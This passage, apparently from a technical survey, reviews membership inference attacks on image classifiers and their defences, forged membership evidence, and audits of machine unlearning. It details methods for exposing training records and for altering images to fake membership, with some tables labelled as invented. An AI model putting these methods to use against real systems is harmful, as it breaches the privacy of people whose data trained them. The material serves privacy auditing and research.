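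The imitative attack gained more by changing the reference models. Ordinary reference models are trained without regard to the target, so their scores on a record vary widely. Du and colleagues first trained ten models to match the target's output probabilities, then continued training them on the candidates, or on chosen substitutes if the candidates were not yet available. They measured how far the target's score on a record lay from the models' average score before and after this further training, without using the record's surroundings.

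RMIA's low results conflict with those of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, who found that it performed almost as well as LiRA when both had many reference models. Du and colleagues used the number of models recommended in each attack's paper, and RMIA's shorter running time suggests that it had fewer. They did not test distance, path length or curvature, so their table shows that adversarial queries add little to LiRA but not whether other local signals would add more.

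### Attacks that find different members

Two attacks with equal scores may still identify different records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, studied this with seven attacks, including LiRA, reference-loss subtraction and the label-only attack that uses shifted copies. They ran each attack six times against the same target at a 10% false positive rate, changing only the random seed.

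The Jaccard index of two runs is the number of members that both found divided by the number that at least one found. If two runs each find 100 members and have 57 in common, the index is 57/143, or 0.40. The index averaged less than 0.4 for the attacks that involve randomness. Two runs that each picked a random 20% of members would score 0.11, so the attacks overlap more than chance would produce, but the list of exposed people still changes a lot when the attacker reruns the attack. Most of the variation came from how the attack divided and shuffled the data for its shadow models. Using more shadow models helped only slightly.

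Accepting only the members that every run found raised precision above 95% for LiRA and the subtraction attack. The label-only attack with shifted copies, the only one of the seven that relies mainly on the record's surroundings, did not improve in the same way. Requiring every run to find a member also left very few discoveries, with most attacks finding fewer than ten of the 15,000 members when each run had a false positive rate of 0.1%.

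Different attacks overlapped even less, with an index generally below 0.1 between the sets of members that two attacks each found in all six runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that an auditor who relies on the single best attack will miss people whom a weaker one would expose. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their combination of attacks found five times as many CIFAR-10 members as the best single attack. But some of the disagreement may be noise, because each run's errors are partly random.

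Disagreement between two attacks is more informative when it is greater than chance. Suri and colleagues compared LiRA with their inverse Hessian attack on 500 members and 500 non-members of the smaller Purchase-100 set. Each attack labelled about 65% of members and 30% of non-members as members. Their published agreement rates imply that only 36% of members were identified by both attacks, whereas independent attacks with these success rates would both have identified 42%. The two attacks therefore tended to find different members, which is some evidence that the parameters contain information that the loss does not. Nobody seems to have published the same calculation for distance or curvature against LiRA.

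### Judging attacks by practical conditions

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) applied a stricter test to 13 well-known attacks, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset. It checked whether the target model's training and test accuracy were at most ten points apart, whether the model's accuracy was within 5% of the best available, whether the attack's precision was at least 95% when one record in ten is a member, and whether the attack was practical to run.

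None of the 61 combinations met all four conditions, and only 16 reached the required precision. Of the 37 for which the original papers reported enough to judge overfitting, 27 used overfitted models. LiRA's precision on Purchase-100 fell from 97.6% with equal numbers of members and non-members to 82% when one record in ten was a member.

Merlin and Morgan were the only local attacks in the review. When about one record in eleven was a member, Morgan's precision met the 95% requirement on Purchase-100X but not on RCV1X. All four target models were overfitted, with gaps of 16 to 47 points between training and test accuracy.

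One of the stricter conditions concerns computation. Jebreel and colleagues classify the computation needed for any attack that trains two or more models as high, which rules out nearly every attack that calibrates for difficulty. This makes sense for an outsider with little computing power, but less sense for a company auditing its own model or an attacker using one of the newer methods that need less computation.

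The precision test is sometimes too lenient. Jebreel and colleagues treat an attack with no observed false positives as perfectly precise at any prior. But if an attack accepts none of 10,000 non-members, its actual false positive rate could still be about 0.03%. At that rate, an attack that finds 2.1% of members, as RMIA does on CIFAR-10 in their table, would have a precision of 89% when one record in ten is a member.

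## How training choices and defences change the signal

Training choices can widen or narrow the gap between members and non-members. Some defences reshape the loss surface around the training records, and others change only the output an attacker sees.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss at each training image x. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss in a small region around it:

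minimise Σ max L(x + v), with every perturbation v limited to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε.

At each step of adversarial training, the trainer uses PGD to find a perturbation of each training image that roughly maximises the loss, then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed copy. This lowers the loss in the region around each training image, but not necessarily around new images. The difference made members easier to identify in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019), where a CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 96% of perturbed training images but only 47% of perturbed test images.

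They compared ordinary training with six robust methods on three image sets. Their attacker calls an image a member if the model's confidence passes a threshold, measured either on the image or on a copy perturbed with PGD. They used the threshold that worked best on the test records, which favours the attacker. The table gives the share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people under varying light.

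| Data | Training | Accuracy on perturbed training images | Accuracy on perturbed test images | Attack on the image itself | Attack on the perturbed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 96.1% | 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Yale Face | Ordinary | 4.5% | 2.9% | 55.9% | 54.3% |
| Yale Face | Adversarial | 99.0% | 77.6% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
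| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 4.4% | 4.1% | 57.1% | 51.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 96.9% | 68.1% | 58.3% | 64.5% |

On Yale Face and Fashion-MNIST, an attack using the perturbed copy is six or seven percentage points more accurate than one using the image itself, so much of the extra leakage comes from the model's behaviour near the image. An attacker who only checked whether the model still classified the perturbed copy correctly would identify membership correctly 74.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Fashion-MNIST, almost as often as one who used the model's confidence.

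The leakage grew with the amount of adversarial training. The better of the two attacks was right 67.2% of the time when Song and colleagues perturbed half of the CIFAR-10 training images instead of all of them, and 66.5% of the time when they perturbed every image but cut ε from 8/255 to 2/255. They also removed 60 training images, ten at a time, and retrained. The network's confidence on the removed images changed more with adversarial training than with ordinary training.

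This effect requires a network that can fit the larger task. Three of the six methods train on a provable upper bound on the loss, which is harder to reduce. On Fashion-MNIST, these networks classified only 75% to 90% of their training images correctly, and the attacks were at most 52.7% accurate, lower than against the ordinary network. On Yale Face, where the networks fitted well, one of these methods raised the attack's accuracy to 76.1%.

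Song and colleagues also penalized the model for treating perturbed and unperturbed images differently. On Yale Face, this raised the model's accuracy on perturbed test images to 88.5% and cut the attack's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%. This supports their explanation that the leak comes from robustness that doesn't carry over to new images. They left open whether robustness and privacy must conflict, and they did not measure true positive rates at low false positive rates.

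Later work has found a similar conflict for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training images from the model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found that reconstruction leakage closely tracks robustness across recent defences and ordinary training methods. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that several defences against inversion work by making models rely on fragile features that adversarial examples exploit. However, an attacker can reconstruct a typical face for a class even if the model behaves the same on members and non-members, so these results do not directly test the 2019 finding.

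### Limiting the slope everywhere

A model can also become robust without leaking more. In *AMUN*, a paper on machine unlearning, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 while preventing each convolutional and fully connected layer from increasing the distance between any two inputs. This keeps the network's Lipschitz constant low, so its output cannot change quickly anywhere.

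The network was trained without 10% of the images and attacked with RMIA, using 128 reference models. The attack distinguished training images from the omitted ones with an AUC of 0.541. For ordinary networks, the AUC for distinguishing training images from test images, which are also non-members, was 0.642. With half of the images left out, the two AUCs were 0.556 and 0.691.

Adversarial training controls the loss near the training images, whereas a Lipschitz limit applies at every input. If the logit of a two-class network can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and two training images from different classes are 4 apart, their margins can add up to at most 4. If each has a margin of 2, the network is 88% confident in both, however long it trains. To become very confident about one odd image, the network would also have to raise its confidence over a wide area around it, which may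 contain non-members.

In more than 97% of cases, the adversarial example was farther from its training image than in the original network. Longer distances help a distance attack only if they increase more for members than for non-members, and there is little reason to expect a limit on the slope to cause this.

The limited networks classified 89.0% of test images correctly, against 94.3% for the ordinary ones. Some of the fall in leakage may therefore come from a looser fit to the training data, as it did with the provable methods on Fashion-MNIST. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute the fall in leakage to smoothness, which acts as regularisation.

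### Early stopping and augmentation

Owners can also stop training early or use augmentation (training on altered copies, such as shifted, mirrored or partly erased images). Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, measured the effect of both on LiRA, with ResNets trained on 30,000 CIFAR images.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
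|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 100% | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| Partly erased images | 99.2% | 76.5% | 10.0% |
| Mirrored images | 98.8% | 72.6% | 4.5% |
| Shifted images | 95.8% | 84.3% | 0.7% |
| All augmentations together | 94.9% | 89.2% | 0.2% |
| Stopped early | 93.6% | 72.3% | 4.6% |
| Stopped much earlier | 86.0% | 68.3% | 0.2% |

Augmentation worked better than early stopping because it reduced the leak and made the network more accurate. Early stopping reduced the leak to a similar level only after test accuracy had fallen from 76.8% to 68.3%.

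Augmentation and adversarial training both train a network on altered copies of each image, yet they had opposite effects. Shifting a photograph imitates the variation among real photographs, so what the network learns from shifted copies also helps it with new images, but what it learns from adversarial perturbations transfers much less well.

Augmentation may still leave a trace in the model's behaviour near a training point. Choquette-Choo and colleagues' attack with shifted copies became much stronger when the model had trained on such copies, and Rahmani and colleagues ran only LiRA. For one augmentation method, LiRA was up to five times as successful when its reference models were trained the same way as the target. When all the augmentations were combined, matching the training made LiRA less successful. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes the target's training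 hard to reproduce.

Rahmani and colleagues ran the LiRA attack on more than 1,000 networks with the same design and training images. The gap between training and test accuracy predicted the attack's success better than test accuracy did, but success still varied by up to a factor of ten among networks with the same gap. Carlini and colleagues had found in 2021 that more accurate models tended to leak more. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that those models had different training sets, whose records differed in difficulty.

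*Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) proves that leakage shrinks as the training set grows and, for smooth convex problems, as regularisation strengthens. Neither change removes the risk for unusual records. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) builds on the observation that even models that generalise well can leak a small subset of their training data.

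### Softer labels

One defence against attacks that exploit peaks of confidence at members is to stop training from rewarding complete confidence. Jalalzai and colleagues proposed this in 2022 to counter their own path-length attack. With K classes, the training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 − ζ and each other class ζ/(K − 1). For ten classes and ζ = 0.1, that is 0.9 for the correct class and about 0.011 for each of the rest. ζ can grow during training, and a variant softens only a random subset of the labels.

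They tested it on handwritten digits, using a network with a single layer of 100 neurons. They kept ζ constant, which makes the method ordinary label smoothing. Validation accuracy was similar for the two variants at ζ = 0.1, and excess confidence fell as ζ rose. At ζ = 0.9, the highest value tested, a softened label gives all ten digits the same probability and so carries no information. They did not run a membership attack on the defended network.

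Lower confidence alone does not hide members. Label smoothing with ζ = 0.1 pulls the confidence on training images towards 0.9. If confidence settles there for members but varies more for non-members, an attacker can look for values close to 0.9. LiRA would do this automatically with reference models trained on smoothed labels.

### Differentially private training

To train a model with differential privacy, the trainer usually computes a separate gradient for each record, shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise before updating the parameters. Shortening the gradients limits how far any one record can move the parameters, and the noise obscures that record's effect.

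The guarantee translates directly into a limit on attacks. Including a record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most the factor e^ε, and one such outcome is that an attack labels the record a member, so

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate.

In practice, the differential privacy guarantee also allows a tiny probability of failure. Ignoring that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members if ε is 1, or 2% if ε is 3. If ε is 7, the formula gives 110%, so it sets no limit.

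This bound applies to distance, path length, curvature and any other score that an attacker computes from the model. None of the other defences here has such a guarantee. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* notes that the guarantee often comes with a large loss of accuracy. The effect on robustness is less settled. In its review of earlier work, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites evidence that private training can make models easier to fool, and a 2023 analysis showing that private models can also be robust.

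### Changing only the reported output

Some defences, such as MemGuard and label-only access, leave the trained model unchanged, and both fail against attacks that measure a point's distance to the decision boundary.

Temperature scaling has the same weakness. The service divides all the logits by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A two-class model with a logit of 4 has a confidence of 98%, which falls to 73% with T = 4. In Song and colleagues' experiments, higher temperatures reduced the accuracy of both confidence attacks on adversarially trained networks.

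However, an attacker who knows T and receives all the probabilities can undo the change by raising each one to the power T and rescaling them to sum to 1. In the example, 0.73 and 0.27 become 0.98 and 0.02 again. Scaling also leaves the predicted class unchanged at every input, so the decision boundary does not move.

A defence can look strong because researchers tested it only against attacks that it happens to disrupt. Smith and colleagues adapted model inversion attacks to each defence and found that models leaked faces at 1.16 to 6.59 times the rates in standard tests. Defences with the strongest reported privacy had the largest increases.

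### Making a non-member look like a member

The same search methods can fool the attacker or auditor. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, reversed the usual adversarial search by repeatedly moving a non-member's pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, changing no pixel by more than a small limit. After up to 100 steps, the image looked the same to a person, but the model was much more confident about it.

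On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, LiRA's AUC was 0.72 for telling members from non-members, and 0.65 when the non-members were altered within a limit of 4/255. In another experiment with the same limit, altered CIFAR-10 images scored higher than real members in about 95% of pairs. That experiment probably used the plain loss attack, since the search for alterations lowers the loss directly. LiRA may be less affected because its reference models also become more confident on the altered image.

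The alteration changes how the model behaves near the image, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the input shrinks as the search approaches a low point of the loss. Among images with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, the gradient had an average length of 1.09 for members and 0.73 for altered non-members. A detector that flags images with short gradients as altered had an AUC of 0.91, or 0.82 when it estimated the gradients from the model's published confidence.

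Gao and colleagues prove that a small enough step shortens the gradient g, but their proof also assumes, without stating it, that gᵀH·sign(g) is positive, where H is the Hessian of the loss. This condition can fail where the loss surface curves downwards.

A careful forger can hide the trace by penalising short gradients during the search. The table shows the cost.

| Strength of the penalty | LiRA's AUC, members against altered non-members | Detector's AUC |
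|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

With the strongest penalty, the detector almost fails, but so does the forgery, because LiRA's AUC is nearly back to 0.72.

Gao and colleagues did not test any attack that relies on the model's behaviour near a record. Merlin might be easier to fool than LiRA, because it treats a record near a local minimum of the loss as a likely member, and the search moves the image towards such a minimum.

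Defences that protect members can make forgery easier. When Gao and colleagues trained the network with regularisation, distillation (training on another model's softened outputs) or differential privacy, LiRA's AUC for telling members from altered non-members fell from 0.65 to between 0.55 and 0.60. In their mixed test, where a quarter of the images were forgeries, AUC fell from 0.68 to between 0.55 and 0.58. Because the test included forgeries, this fall does not show how well the defences protect members from an ordinary attack.

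These results weaken membership tests as proof of training. A photographer could alter an unpublished picture, submit it for testing and accuse a company of training on it. The test's false positive rate would not protect the company, because it applies to randomly drawn non-members, not to an image the accuser has altered. The forger needs access to the model and control over the file, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulation fails if the auditor can obtain the original image directly.

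## Testing unlearned models near forgotten data

Defences applied during training can't help someone who wants a record removed from a model that already exists. Privacy laws in the European Union and California let people ask for their data to be deleted. If a patient asks a hospital to delete an X-ray, erasing the file doesn't change a classifier that was trained on it.

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of certain training records from a model. These records form the forget set, and the other training records form the retain set. Unlearned models are compared with a retrained model, which the owner trains from scratch on the retain set alone. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) defines unlearning for classifiers by the observed behaviour of retrained models.

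Retraining is exact but takes a lot of compute. An owner can reduce the compute needed by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. Deleting a record then means retraining only the model whose part contained it. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing parameters, for example by training a little longer on the retain set, and need testing.

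A retrained model may still classify most forgotten records correctly. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and then removed 2,000 photographs of aeroplanes, half of that class's training images. The retrained model still recognised 90.5% of them, because it had learned from the other 2,000. The table compares it with three approximate unlearning methods. The last column comes from a simple membership attack based on the model's confidence.

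| Model | Forget images misclassified | Test images misclassified | Forget images the attack calls non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Retrained | 9.5% | 6.7% | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned with added noise | 10.7% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 61.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% |

Plain fine-tuning hardly changed the model's behaviour on the forget images. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, far overshot the standard and still failed to hide the images, since the attack classified all of them as members. The attack is crude, however, as it also classified 77.5% of these images as training data for the retrained model, which had never trained on them.

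The standard changes when the owner removes a whole class, because a model retrained without any aeroplanes, for example, never predicts "aeroplane" and divides its probability among the remaining classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that existing methods suppress the removed class but do not reproduce the retrained model's probabilities for the other classes, so an attacker can detect the removal from the probabilities of similar classes.

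### How a distance test would work

These measurements use the forget records themselves. A distance test would check whether the decision boundary around them has moved too.

1. The auditor trains several models on the retain set, with different random seeds.
2. The auditor measures each forget record's adversarial distance in these models and in the unlearned model, with the same norm and a search that stops close to the boundary, such as FAB.
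3. The auditor compares the two sets of distances. Forget records should lie as far from the boundary in the unlearned model as they do in the retrained ones.

The medians below are invented.

| Model | Median distance of the forget records | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | The model trained on these records |
| Retrained | 0.6 | The standard |
| Unlearned, method A | 0.8 | A trace of the records remains |
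| Unlearned, method B | 0.3 | The method has over-corrected |

Method B also exposes the forgotten records. Ordinary new images of the same kind lie about 0.6 from the boundary, so an attacker with reference models would notice a group at 0.3. An attack that labels only records far from the boundary as members would miss them, but LiRA can use a deviation in either direction.

The auditor has to compare the models record by record, because their median distances could match even if the distances for individual records differed. If half of the forget records lay at 0.2 and the other half at 1.0, for example, the median could still be 0.6. Retrained models also differ from one another, so the auditor can conclude little from a distance of 0.8 for a record whose distance varies widely among them.

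The auditor should run the same test on images that no model trained on. If unlearning has halved the distances for those images too, the method has made the whole network fragile, and short distances at the forget records are much weaker evidence about those records in particular.

This test avoids two problems of distance-based membership inference. Each image serves as its own control, so its difficulty affects both sides of the comparison. Differences in how images are prepared, such as the padding in the 2022 experiments, also cancel out if the auditor gives every model the same file.

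### Existing tests that come close

No published study appears to have run the distance test in this form. Hsu and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work, measuring the smallest perturbation that makes a model recognise a forgotten record again. They expect a small perturbation to indicate that the record was once in the training data. This distance applies to records that the unlearned model misclassifies, for which the ordinary adversarial distance is zero. An auditor could put both distances on one scale by giving misclassified records negative values.

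*Instance-Level Difficulty* (2024) measured how far forget records lie from the decision boundary to test whether that distance predicts how hard they are to unlearn. It estimated the distance with DeepFool, a search that treats the network as linear at each step, and by treating the last layer as a linear classifier. Neither estimate correlated with difficulty. This result doesn't show whether the distances after unlearning match those in a retrained model.

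*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) compares unlearned networks with a retrained one under adversarial attack. Its method kept accuracy on the retained classes closer to the retrained network's than other methods did, and accuracy on the forgotten class stayed at zero. The zero accuracy is weak evidence of forgetting, because the usual attack raises the loss on the correct class and so pushes an already misclassified image further from the forgotten class. A search for residual traces would have to move the image towards that class.

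*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) measures over-correction by testing the unlearned model on perturbed copies of the forget records. The metric shows how well the model preserves the original's knowledge around those records, excluding the information it should lose. The auditor needs neither the retain set nor a retrained model. However, the original is a less suitable standard than a retrained model, because retraining without the forget records also moves the decision boundary.

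The closest published relative is an attack. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2025), in *Apollo*, assume an attacker who sees only the unlearned model's labels and can train shadow models on similar data. They adapt the single-query attacks of 2024 and look for two kinds of input near the record:

- **Under-unlearning:** the original and unlearned models give the record's label, but a retrained model does not.
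- **Over-unlearning:** the original and retrained models give the record's label, but the unlearned model does not.

The invented distances show where such inputs lie if the boundary is in the same direction from the record in every model. At 0.7 from the record in that direction, the retrained model has changed its label but method A's model has not. At 0.45, method B's model has changed its label but the retrained model has not. One query at the right point can therefore detect either failure without a search for the exact distance to the boundary.

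Tang and colleagues report that the attack can identify forgotten records with relatively high precision. However, the attacker in their game only has to distinguish forgotten records from records the model never trained on. A retained record at a distance of 1.0 would also keep its label at 0.7, so an input that detects under-unlearning can't separate forgotten records from retained ones.

### Residual knowledge

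Hsu and colleagues measure the surroundings with random copies of each record, an idea that first appeared in a workshop paper, *Are We Really Unlearning?* (2025). Let m be the unlearned model, a the retrained model and x′ a randomly perturbed copy of a forget record with correct label y. The residual knowledge of the record is

r = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y].

To estimate the ratio for a forgotten record, the auditor has both models classify 100 slightly altered copies of it, then divides the unlearned model's number of correct answers by the retrained model's. If the unlearned model gets 80 right and the retrained model 50, the ratio is 1.6. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model classifies inputs near the record correctly more often than it should. Hsu and colleagues average the ratios across the forget set.

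For a two-class linear classifier, the ratio in effect compares a record's distances from the two models' decision boundaries. With noise of standard deviation 0.03 on each pixel value, a record that keeps its label in 80% of copies lies about 0.025 from the boundary, and one that keeps it in 50% lies on the boundary. But the ratio barely detects differences in distance for records further away. If a record lies 0.8 from one model's boundary and 0.6 from the other's, practically no copy crosses either boundary, so both models classify all 100 copies correctly and the ratio is 1. Noise strong enough to reveal the difference would make the image unrecognizable.

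The definition also has several weaknesses.

- Hsu and colleagues treat ratios below 1 as more tolerable, although over-correction can expose records too.
- They state that a ratio of 1 can occur only if the models are the same. Two models can each get 50 copies right and disagree about which 50.
- Averaging ratios favours values above 1. If the scores are 80 against 40 on one record and 40 against 80 on another, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, though both models got 120 copies right.
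- The ratio is undefined when the retrained model gets no copy right, which is the normal case after the removal of a whole class. Hsu and colleagues plot it for that case anyway, so their code must handle zeros in some way the formula does not show.

### The 7% finding

Hsu and colleagues report that more than 7% of CIFAR-10 forget records have residual knowledge at a perturbation size of about 0.03. This is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, so a typical noisy copy is about 0.03 × √3072, or 1.7, from the original in the ℓ2 norm. That is far outside the ball of radius 0.03 in the definition.

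The figure applies only to fine-tuning with noise added to each parameter update. The share of records with a ratio above 1 peaked at 9.3% with noise of 0.019 and was 7.1% at 0.028. On a smaller set of 1,000 images in five classes, 48% of the 100 forget images had a ratio above 1 with noise of 0.031 after unlearning with a method that treats the network as linear in its parameters.

The noisy fine-tuning method also failed badly in the other direction. The table shows the share of noisy copies of the CIFAR-10 forget images that each model misclassified.

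| Noise | Original | Retrained | Fine-tuned with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 0.013 | 0.6% | 14.8% | 50.1% |
| 0.031 | 16.6% | 26.7% | 90.9% |

At noise of 0.031, the noisily fine-tuned model was mostly wrong near the forget images and did better than the retrained model around only a few of them. Its errors could come from over-correction at those images or from parameter noise that made the whole network fragile. Evaluating the model on noisy test images would help distinguish the two.

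The 7% also lacks a baseline. Suppose two models retrained with different seeds each misclassify 10% of the forget images, with 6% misclassified by both. The first model correctly classifies 4% that the second gets wrong, although neither trained on any of them. Hsu and colleagues compare the retrained model only with itself, which always gives a ratio of 1. A second retrained model would show how many ratios above 1 arise by chance.

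The published share may also be too low. On the smaller set without noise, the retrained model misclassified 13 of the 100 forget images and the unlearned model misclassified seven, so at least six were classified correctly only by the unlearned model. Yet the published share of images with a ratio above 1 at zero noise is 0%. The count apparently leaves out the clearest cases, which are records for which the retrained model classifies no copy correctly.

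Computing the ratio requires a retrained model, which an owner could simply deploy instead of the unlearned one. The ratio is therefore a tool for auditors, who can use it to test unlearning methods on problems small enough for retraining before someone applies the methods to larger ones. An outsider would have to replace the retrained model with shadow models, as Tang and colleagues do.

### Is disagreement inevitable?

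Hsu and colleagues also argue that unlearned and retrained models must differ near the forgotten data, even when the unlearning method has a formal guarantee. An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining if, for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same holds with unlearning and retraining swapped.

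Their first proposition states that, with probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), the chances of finding a given adversarial example against the two models differ by a factor of at least e^(2ε). But the lemma behind it proves only that 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)) is an upper bound on the probability of a gap this large.

Perfect unlearning is a counterexample to the proposition. If unlearning and retraining produce exactly the same distribution of models, they satisfy the definition for every ε and δ, including ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. For those values, the proposition predicts a large gap with a probability of about 3%, but there is no gap. Hsu and colleagues themselves note that a search for adversarial examples is a computation on the model, so the original guarantee also applies to its results.

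The second proposition treats inputs as points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. It assumes that the two models agree on at most half of the sphere. It then concludes that, with probability at least

[2δ/(1 − e^(−ε))] × {1 − O[√(π/8) · exp(−2ε − (d − 1)τ²/2)]},

the models disagree at an input or somewhere within a distance τ of it. The first factor comes from the same misread lemma. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it is only about 0.003%, which is far from inevitable.

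The geometric part is sound. In high dimensions, most of a sphere lies close to any region that covers half of it. With d = 3,072 and τ = 0.03, at most 16% of the sphere is further than τ from such a region. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so this τ corresponds to moving the original image by about 0.8.

The argument then depends on the premise that the models agree on at most half of the inputs. Hsu and colleagues justify this by remarking that problems with more than two classes easily satisfy it. That would be true of models that guessed at random, but unlearning aims to make two trained models alike. In their experiment, the original and retrained models agreed on 89.8% of the forget images, and the noisily fine-tuned and retrained models agreed on 81.6%. The plainly fine-tuned and retrained models must agree on at least 87% of test images, since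 both classify more than 93% correctly.

The premise can hold for a damaged model. With noise of 0.031, the noisily fine-tuned model agreed with the retrained one on only 20% of the copies. The premise might also hold over the whole sphere, but most points there look like static rather than photographs, so that would reveal little about real images.

The geometric argument would still hold under a weaker premise. If the models disagree on just 1% of the sphere, moving by 0.052 reaches that region from at least half of the sphere, and moving by a further 0.03 reaches it from 84%. Disagreement may therefore be common near random points even when the models agree almost everywhere.

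Disagreement between an unlearned model and a retrained one near forgotten data would not show that the unlearned model has kept information. For the same geometric reason, two models retrained with different seeds also disagree somewhere, though neither was trained on the forgotten records. Exact unlearning makes the probability distributions over models identical, but individual models can still differ and disagree, contrary to what Hsu and colleagues write. The residual knowledge ratio is a better test because it measures whether the disagreements favour the forgotten label.

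### Comparing the model before and after deletion

An attacker who kept access to the original model can compare it with the unlearned one. Good unlearning does not prevent this attack and may make it easier.

| Record | Distance in the original model | Distance after unlearning | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Retained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Never in the data | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

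After unlearning, a forgotten record looks like one that was never in the data, as it should. But the attacker can detect the deletion from the fall from 1.0 to 0.6. If the owner had changed nothing, the record would look retained and this attacker would learn nothing about the deletion.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) introduced such an attack using probabilities. The attacker queries the original and unlearned models on a record, combines the two lists of probabilities and passes them to a classifier that decides whether the record was in the original training set. The attack often did better than ordinary membership inference on the original model, especially when that model generalised well. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), the 2020 paper found that publishing only labels was an effective defence.

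Lu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Label-only membership inference attacks on machine unlearning without dependence of posteriors*, got around that defence by perturbing the record and comparing how the two models' labels change. Their attack uses the difference column of the table, with resistance to perturbation in place of confidence. Of the before-and-after attacks, it relies most directly on the model's behaviour around a record.

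Later attacks also target the retained data. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for some records to be deleted, then queries the original and unlearned models about other people's records. The score is the change in confidence in the correct class. Xue, Hu and colleagues found that confidence changes little on retained records, which the model has memorised, and more on records it never trained on. The attacker then computes a likelihood ratio as in LiRA, but uses the same two curves for every record.

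They also state a theorem that access to both models reveals extra information exactly when the changes between them are distributed differently for members and non-members. This isn't quite right, because the change may repeat what one model already reveals. For example, a record's confidence of 0.999 has little room to change, whether the record is a member or just easy to predict. Comparing the attack with one that uses only calibrated confidence from a single model would show how much the second model adds.

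In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) sort records into all three groups in the table. Their attack trains a classifier on the differences and sums of the two models' probabilities. The invented distances show that both help, because the difference identifies the forgotten record and the sum separates the retained record from the one that was never in the data.

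The attack classified 95.6% of records correctly on a ResNet trained on small photographs in many classes. The model's owner had used the exact unlearning method that splits the data into parts, so the result doesn't depend on any flaw in approximate unlearning.

Fu, Naderloui and colleagues also found that retraining made the retained records more vulnerable to membership inference. An ordinary membership attack correctly identified 80.3% of retained CIFAR-10 images as members before the deletion and 90.9% afterwards. These figures leave out false positives, so if the attack also mistook more non-members for members after retraining, the rise would overstate the extra leakage.

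Whether an attacker can access both the original and the unlearned model depends on the service. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues point to commercial platforms that keep several versions of a model, and Xue, Hu and colleagues argue that users need both versions to check that a deletion happened. Tang and colleagues consider access to the original unrealistic for many online services, so *Apollo* does not use it.

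### Fine-tuning the forgotten data back

*Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how it responds, without changing the record. The idea is that an unlearned model may give the right outputs while its parameters remain close to values that fit the forgotten data. The attack uses how the loss changes as the parameters move, whereas distance and curvature describe how it changes as the input moves.

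To find out whether the owner removed a particular class, the attacker proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on examples of the candidate class, together with retained data or a substitute for it.
2. The attacker counts the training steps until the model classifies that class accurately.
3. The score is 1 minus this count divided by the maximum number of steps, averaged over several learning rates. A high score suggests that the model had trained on the class before.

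If the model learns one candidate class in 20 of 200 steps and another in 120, their scores are 0.9 and 0.4.

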